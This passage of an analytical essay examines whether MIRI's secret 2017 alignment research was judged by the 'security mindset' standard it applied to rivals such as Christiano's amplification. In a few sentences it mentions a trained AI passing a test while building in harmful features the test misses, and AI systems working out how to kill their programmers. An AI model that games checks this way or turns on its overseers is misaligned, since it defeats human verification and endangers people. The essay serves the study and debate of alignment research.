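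The same employee also mentioned a shortage of people. MIRI most wanted people who could generate promising new ideas about alignment, and they seemed to be rare. Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but to pursue them all MIRI also needed project leaders who could understand what was hopeful about them without his constant correction. In 2018 MIRI had been looking for engineers to help develop its existing ideas, but by 2022 it most needed new ones.

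Demski thought that secret research is significantly slower than public research because it gets less feedback, though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how the secret work was supposed to help. People at MIRI always had the idea that something would happen if its researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. He may not have known the 2017 work in detail, since his main subject was agent foundations, which MIRI partly published. But he worked under the nondisclosure policy for years, and his complaint fits MIRI's own report that shorter feedback cycles in 2020 led it to change course.

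By early 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the difficulty of alignment, and thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to solve it at all. They favoured first making people more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leaving the problem to those people. In the 2025 interview *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked at MIRI for seven years and helped to develop logical induction, defended a related plan to stop the development of AGI and use genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment.

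If alignment is too hard for any living researcher, that would explain MIRI's failure. But one project's failure is weak evidence that alignment is that hard, especially when the project's leader could not tell whether he had carried it out badly. Yudkowsky and Soares had other reasons to think so, including the slow progress they saw across the field.

Critics have suggested a different weakness, Yudkowsky's view of neural networks. In a review of his and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier wrote that he had been highly sceptical of them for years, which he has since admitted was a mistake. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, apparently Duncan Sabien, replied to this sort of criticism by saying that the choice between kinds of AI had never been crucial to MIRI's argument, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to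 make safe.

That is a fair defence of MIRI's case that AI is dangerous, but it does not cover the 2017 directions, which were a bet on a particular kind of AI. A group that underestimates deep learning will also overestimate how long it has to develop an alternative. Underestimating deep learning can explain only part of the choice, though. AlphaGo had already impressed MIRI's researchers by April 2017, and their main objection to gradient descent was that nobody could understand the systems it produced.

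Speaking for himself, the same employee was proud of agent foundations, which he called "a slam dunk at the time". He thought a later research effort had been "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced "(essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea that might have been amazing. This sounds like the 2017 directions, but he dated it to 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was already giving them up. He may have had the dates wrong or meant a later attempt.

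He concluded that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often. The 2017 directions had owners, since Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the ideas, but outsiders never learned enough to judge how clear the plan was. He also said that MIRI's internal estimates of a project's chances had been fairly accurate. MIRI has not published an estimate for the 2017 directions. The closest it came was saying in 2018 that nobody there expected them to end soon.

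## Whether MIRI judged its own work by the standard it set for others

When MIRI gave up the 2017 directions, its leaders added that they remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals made elsewhere. Losing hope in their own approach had not made them more hopeful about the ones they had rejected. This looks like a double standard, but whether it was one depends on what MIRI asked of other people's work and what it could reasonably have asked of its own.

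### The security mindset

Yudkowsky explained the standard in two MIRI dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) and its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In them, a computer security professional called Coral tells Amber, a philanthropist, why most attempts to build secure systems fail. Many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Coral calls "ordinary paranoia". Fewer question their own reasoning about why the system is safe. Coral uses the security expert Bruce Schneier's phrase "security mindset" for the two abilities together.

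Their main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that a thief will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer has to be able to find the key, so a thief who controls the computer may find it too. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection, because a thief who can read one can probably read the others. A better design stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to reverse. The designers then no longer have to assume that nobody can read the file.

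Coral thinks a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and that this story should contain as few assumptions as possible. She suggests writing the story down, breaking each assumption into plain facts, and asking whether one really believes them. She rejects the assumption "Nobody can guess the password" because it only restates what the designers want. She replaces it with the assumptions that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

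The limit on guesses depends in turn on simpler claims. The system allows one guess a second on each connection, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections and gives up within a month. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets at most about 780 billion guesses. Fifty coin tosses have about 1,100 trillion possible outcomes, so the chance of guessing a particular password is less than one in a thousand, and anyone who doubts this can point to the number they think is wrong.

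Yudkowsky also gave an example from AI. He had once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight, and the other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess how fast it would improve. The system should suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, he said, so that the design is safe on this point whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond.

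He was trying to write such a story for AGI. He begins his draft by admitting that some settings of a neural network would lead it to work out how to kill its programmers. He then states a belief that gradient descent, with a particular measure of error, reaches only settings with certain properties, and that no setting with those properties would lead to this. He conceded that the draft still relied too much on the language of goals. He also didn't specify the properties, which nobody in 2017 could have done.

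In its fundraising post at the end of that year, MIRI said that the developers of an AGI would have to use the method, checking every assumption behind their account of its safety. MIRI also said it would consider a project "operationally adequate" to build an AGI only if it had good security, closed research, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

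### Proposals, programmes and claims of progress

MIRI did not say whether the standard applied to unfinished research. Someone who offers a finished alignment proposal claims that an AGI built in a certain way will be safe, so critics can ask for the full explanation and look for a false assumption. Researchers still working on a problem make no such claim, and it would be silly to reject their programme because they haven't solved it yet. But if they claim to be making progress, others can reasonably ask how they know.

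MIRI had an explicit yardstick for proposals by 2020. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared the leading ideas for aligning systems built with the machine learning of the day. He asked four things of each proposal:

- whether the goal that developers train the system towards is a good one ("outer alignment")
- whether the trained system will really pursue that goal ("inner alignment")
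- whether developers could train the system as cheaply as a less safe one
- whether the finished system would be as capable as its rivals

Yudkowsky had already tested one of the leading proposals, Christiano's amplification. In this scheme an AI learns to imitate a person, many copies of the imitation cooperate on harder questions, and a new AI learns to imitate the whole group. In objections MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the scheme work. He argued that an imitation exact enough to preserve the person's good intentions would require an AI that was already dangerously powerful, while a cruder imitation might lose them.

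The second dialogue is more useful for research programmes. Amber has invested in a company that makes drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its founder, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype. Coral is appalled. She accepts that every start-up's plan turns out to be wrong, but says that with a written plan a team knows "which results should set off alarms" and when one of its beliefs has proved false. MIRI also has her advise Amber to give up on projects nobody can save. She puts the odds against Mr Topaz at a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still practically hopeless. The same improvement would take a project with a 15 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent, because odds of 15 to 85 become 75 to 85.

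Claims of progress need other people to check them. Coral says that when someone in computer security proposes a new idea, colleagues traditionally gather to look for reasons it might fail. She considers this so basic that she counts it as ordinary paranoia.

### The three programmes compared

| | Agent foundations | Machine learning agenda | The 2017 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Work out the theory of idealised reasoners, so that developers understand the problem | Find ways to align advanced systems that resemble present-day machine learning | Find new foundations for optimisation that are transparent and easy to align |
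| Stated test of success | Progress on a published list of problems; from 2018, less confusion | A demanding bar for any solution, but none for the programme | Less confusion, and early achievements that MIRI did not name |
| Who could check | Anyone who read the papers; MIRI also published yearly scores, and Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews | Anyone who read the agenda and the few results | MIRI's own staff, under its secrecy policy |
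| Time to a verdict | Ten years, until MIRI ended its support in 2024 | About a year, though MIRI gave its explanation only in November 2018 | Three years and eight months |
| Reason given | Unlikely to produce significant results in time | Problems less tractable than expected; researchers moved on | Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it, partly because it was too slow |

MIRI judged its 2017 research directions most harshly, and those were the ones outsiders could least check. It could have protected its reputation by letting them end without comment, since nobody else knew enough to contradict it. But only the agent foundations agenda had a public list of problems that readers could use to judge the programme as a whole, and MIRI set that test aside in 2018.

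### The case that MIRI was consistent

Yudkowsky said Christiano lacked a workable alignment scheme, but he did not claim that MIRI had one. "I can't point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI," he wrote at the end of his objections. He thought it odd to expect anyone to have a workable scheme yet. In his view, a sensible researcher would have ideas that dealt with some of the difficulties and created others, and would clearly identify the large unsolved areas. He considered even one idea that squarely attacked a single difficulty a large and unusual accomplishment.

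Yudkowsky thought one of Christiano's insights might prove vital. An AI trained to produce something that passes a test might also build in harmful features that the test doesn't detect. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem, because its output would have only the properties of that person's own work. Yudkowsky rejected amplification as a proposal but strongly supported it as research, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. People who accuse MIRI of a double standard can easily miss this distinction.

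MIRI was also modest about its own new work. When it announced its hiring plans at the end of 2017, it warned in a footnote that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work", and that donors should not expect immediate success. Three years later MIRI dropped the research its director had been most excited about. It had plenty of money and its donors were not pressing it to stop, so its leaders were following Coral's advice about hopeless projects even though this was somewhat against their own interests.

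In 2022 a MIRI employee described the research MIRI wanted from other people as long shots that would help a great deal if they worked, even under pessimistic assumptions about AI. The employee thought most of the field instead chose work that was more likely to succeed but would be useful only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. MIRI's own attempt to replace gradient descent was the kind of long shot the employee described, so MIRI was asking others to take the sort of risk it had taken itself. The failure of that attempt doesn't show that it was unreasonable to try.

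Salamon, the MIRI board member, wrote that once she saw MIRI's work as deconfusion, it seemed to be "taking a straight shot at what looks like the critical thing". Even Christiano accepted part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to an essay in which Yudkowsky listed the reasons he expected AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force anyone to solve it in time, and researchers will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He also agreed that many alignment projects avoid the main difficulties because people choose the problems that are easiest to make progress on, and that no current plan was very likely to work without major revision.

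MIRI was not alone in trusting its own sense of progress. In 2018 Christiano wrote that his "subjective experience" of working on amplification was of "continuous significant progress rather than being stuck". Soares wrote much the same about the 2017 directions a year later. Any objection to treating Soares's impression as evidence applies equally to Christiano's.

### The case that MIRI was not consistent

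Christiano also proposed an experiment, however. When Yudkowsky doubted that a group of limited agents could invent an advanced mathematical technique, Christiano replied that one obvious way to convince him was to "actually run the experiment". He wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those. The results would not have shown that amplification was safe, but they would have let others see which of the two was wrong. MIRI did not offer such a test for the 2017 directions.

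Deconfusion need not be hard to test. Soares thought that such results pass easily from one person to another, as Cantor's had. In his AI example, even serious people in 1998 said things that now sound muddled, such as that people could simply unplug a dangerous system, while twenty years later a 14-year-old could avoid those muddles by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A reasonable test, then, is whether outsiders who study a result stop making mistakes they made before. Logical induction arguably passes, since a reader of that paper can say how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Nobody outside MIRI could apply the test to the 2017 directions.

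Even MIRI's published work was hard to judge by this standard. Soares apologised in a footnote because all the papers he had written for academic journals did "a pretty bad job" of saying what he had previously been confused about. He blamed this on AI having no venue for such results. But if a paper is meant to record that its authors are less confused, readers need to know what the confusion was. MIRI was similarly reticent about its reasons for working in secret. Soares wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why", and that he was not offering an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position. This was candid, but Coral's method consists largely of asking why one believes each part of the story.

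MIRI could answer, correctly, that its own standard required secrecy, since closed research and good security were among its conditions for an adequate AGI project. But this creates a conflict within the standard, because a project that keeps its reasoning private loses the colleagues who would look for flaws in it. MIRI could have reduced the conflict by showing its work to a few trusted outsiders. In 2018 it listed sharing results with other closed safety groups as one of the options that secrecy left open.

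Such outsiders would have been hard to choose, because Coral thinks, in the dialogues, that only people with a security mindset can reliably recognise it in others. When Amber asks how people can know that they have this rare skill and are not overrating themselves, Coral mostly warns her about the opposite mistake, of talented people being too modest to develop it. MIRI left Amber's question without a real answer. This matters less in computer security, because attackers eventually break into bad systems whatever the designers think of themselves. AGI research had no such test in 2017, so a group that was mistaken about its own abilities could stay mistaken for a long time.

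MIRI also fell short of Coral's advice about plans. It had not published the early achievements its researchers were looking for, so nobody else can tell whether it had missed any of them when Soares reported slow progress in 2019. Continuing to hire was defensible, since delays are normal in basic research. But MIRI was growing fastest when the only evidence of progress it had published was its director's feeling of being less confused each week.

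MIRI's one public target was a brute-force account of aligned AGI, which Soares hoped in 2015 to have within five years. The five years ended in the summer of 2020, and MIRI's announcement that December did not mention the target. The target belonged to agent foundations and was only a hope, so missing it was no disgrace. But Coral would have expected the organisation to say that the date had passed and to explain what MIRI had learned.

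Yudkowsky also objected that one version of Christiano's scheme would run a million times slower than an ordinary system, and thought a slowdown of about twenty times might be tolerable. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was hopeless and thought even tenfold was nearly so. MIRI was not trying to make its new foundations faster or more efficient than existing machine learning, and it never published a figure for the slowdown it would accept, though it may have had one in mind. Its plan put the 2017 directions in roughly the position that Coral describes to Amber as "positively nightmarish", where a secure product has to reach the market before an insecure one even though building anything securely takes longer.

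Christiano wrote that agent foundations might help with the main problems if MIRI planned to do without large-scale machine learning, but that this would be a very serious handicap, like trying to "beat Google at building an AGI without using large-scale ML". Otherwise, he thought that working on decision theory or logical uncertainty looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties", since the difficulties Yudkowsky had found in amplification would also arise for systems designed with the help of MIRI's theory. A commenter defending MIRI replied that Soares expected any aligned AGI to combine ordinary machine learning with parts that looked quite different. In the commenter's view, the real disagreement was about how much anyone could achieve with the machine learning methods of 2018.

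Christiano's more general complaint, in 2022, was that when a technique does not solve a problem immediately, Yudkowsky too easily becomes pessimistic about research on it. Finding a flaw is enough to show that a proposal fails, but to show that a line of research will fail, one has to argue that future researchers will not find any version without the flaw. Christiano thought that this required engaging with the best existing versions of the idea, and that Yudkowsky had not done so.

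Yudkowsky's objection about a millionfold slowdown is a good illustration. He was attacking a plan to train a million separate predictors and use their disagreements to expose the dishonest ones. The objection was sound, but by the time he wrote, Christiano had also become pessimistic about the plan, which had been one of three candidate techniques. Christiano now preferred methods for verifying what a system would do and for understanding its internal workings.

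Soares and many of his colleagues kept some hope in the theory behind the 2017 directions, and did not treat the failure of the versions they had tried as proof that no version would work. Yudkowsky sometimes made the same allowance for Christiano's idea, amplification, as when he wrote "who knows what further insights may really bring?" But in the same paragraph he summed up his objections by saying that amplification was fundamentally not a way to get an aligned AGI, unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. He may have been right, since some ideas are too flawed for further work to save. But MIRI was inconsistent, because it published its reasons for thinking Christiano's idea was fundamentally flawed and withheld what others would need to decide whether its own was too.

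### What the failure implied about other approaches

In its 2020 announcement, MIRI wrote that becoming more pessimistic about its own directions "hasn't reduced our pessimism about the field of alternatives". This is not obviously wrong, because the failure of one approach to alignment doesn't make the others more likely to work, and may even suggest that the whole problem is harder than it looked.

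How strongly a project's failure suggests that alignment is hard depends on how likely the project was to fail anyway. The following figures are illustrative, and nobody at MIRI has published any. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is so hard that hardly any approach would work in the time available. A project like MIRI's has a 95 per cent chance of failing if alignment is that hard, and a 70 per cent chance if it is not, because most ambitious research fails. In 1,000 such cases, the project fails in 475 of the 500 where alignment is that hard and in 350 of the other 500. Alignment is therefore that hard in 475 of the 825 failures, so a failure raises the probability from 50 to about 58 per cent.

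The failure raises the estimate from 50 to 58 per cent. The most important figure is the 70 per cent, which represents how well MIRI would have done on a problem that was not exceptionally hard.

| Chance that MIRI fails if the problem is not that hard | Chance that the problem is hard, after MIRI fails |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 51 per cent |

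Someone who thinks MIRI was the group most likely to succeed should learn a good deal from its failure. Christiano thought MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so he had little to learn from it. He wrote that MIRI's failure to find a "coherent formula for corrigibility" was "not much evidence that corrigibility is 'unworkable'", and that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is. MIRI itself warned that most experiments fail. If it really expected to fail most of the time, it too could learn little from its failure about other people's chances.

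How much the failure should change someone's view also depends on their prior opinion. Using the original figures, someone who already thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the problem was hard would move only to about 92 per cent. Yudkowsky was probably in a similar position, which explains how the failure could leave his view of the field almost unchanged.

The calculation so far treats failure as a single event, but Soares named three possible causes and could not choose between them. Only one, the inherent difficulty of the domain, is a reason to expect other approaches to fail too. If MIRI carried out the work badly, that is not evidence against groups with different ideas. If the underlying theory was flawed, the flaw need not affect anyone who does not use it. Amplification, for instance, relies on training systems by gradient descent, which the 2017 directions were meant to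 replace.

If MIRI's research failed because of bad execution or flawed theory, the failure reflects on MIRI's judgement of what is promising. Its leaders had thought the theory was good and that they could carry it out, so either way they were wrong about something they had studied closely for years. They had relied on the same judgement when they dismissed the alternatives.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 approaches to alignment could work. A good judge approves 80 of these, along with 90 that could not work. A poor judge also approves 170, but at random, so only 17 of them could work. The theory behind an approved approach would then turn out to be flawed 53 per cent of the time with a good judge and 90 per cent of the time with a poor one. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that MIRI was a good judge should be about 84 per cent sure after learning that it had backed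 one approach with a flawed theory.

That only slightly raises the chance that an approach MIRI rejected could work. A good judge rejects 830 approaches, of which 20, or 2.4 per cent, could work, while 10 per cent of a poor judge's rejects could work, the same as the average for all approaches. For someone who began 90 per cent sure of MIRI's judgement, the chance that a rejected approach could work rises from about 3.2 to 3.6 per cent. On these figures MIRI should have become less pessimistic, but by so little that its leaders could hardly have noticed. For someone who began 50 per cent sure, the chance rises from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent. The estimate depends more on how far one trusted MIRI beforehand than on the failure.

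MIRI had been hopeful about its own approach and harsh about most others. A group biased towards its own ideas should lower its rating of those ideas and raise its rating of other people's. MIRI's defenders could argue that a group that has overrated one approach may be overrating others, and should perhaps become gloomier about all of them. This would be a good argument if MIRI had been too generous to its own work and everyone else's alike.

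Checking MIRI's specific objections against later events would be a better test of its view of the alternatives. One objection to amplification was that imitating people closely is harder than outperforming them, just as it is harder to build a Go program that convincingly copies a past master than one that beats him. In 2022 Christiano argued that five years of progress in language models, which learn by predicting human writing, was significant evidence that training AI to imitate human thought might be economically competitive when AI first transforms the world. He put the chance at roughly even and suspected that Yudkowsky would have lost credibility on the question if he had made firm predictions. This weakens the objection about difficulty, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's worry that a slightly inaccurate imitation might not share the good intentions of the person it copies.

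Much of MIRI's pessimism also rests on claims that its 2017 research directions could not have tested. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for an annual review of posts on the online forum LessWrong, treats the two men as representatives of opposite camps, which it calls "Prosers" and "Poets", after "prosaic" alignment, research that assumes AGI will resemble present-day machine learning. One view in the discussion of the review was that the two sides differ mostly about whether developers could stop at a system that does research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people. Christiano expected such systems to speed up alignment research well before AI became catastrophically dangerous. MIRI's search for a new kind of optimiser had no bearing on that question, so its leaders had no reason in 2020 to change their minds about it or to treat the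 search's failure as support for their side.
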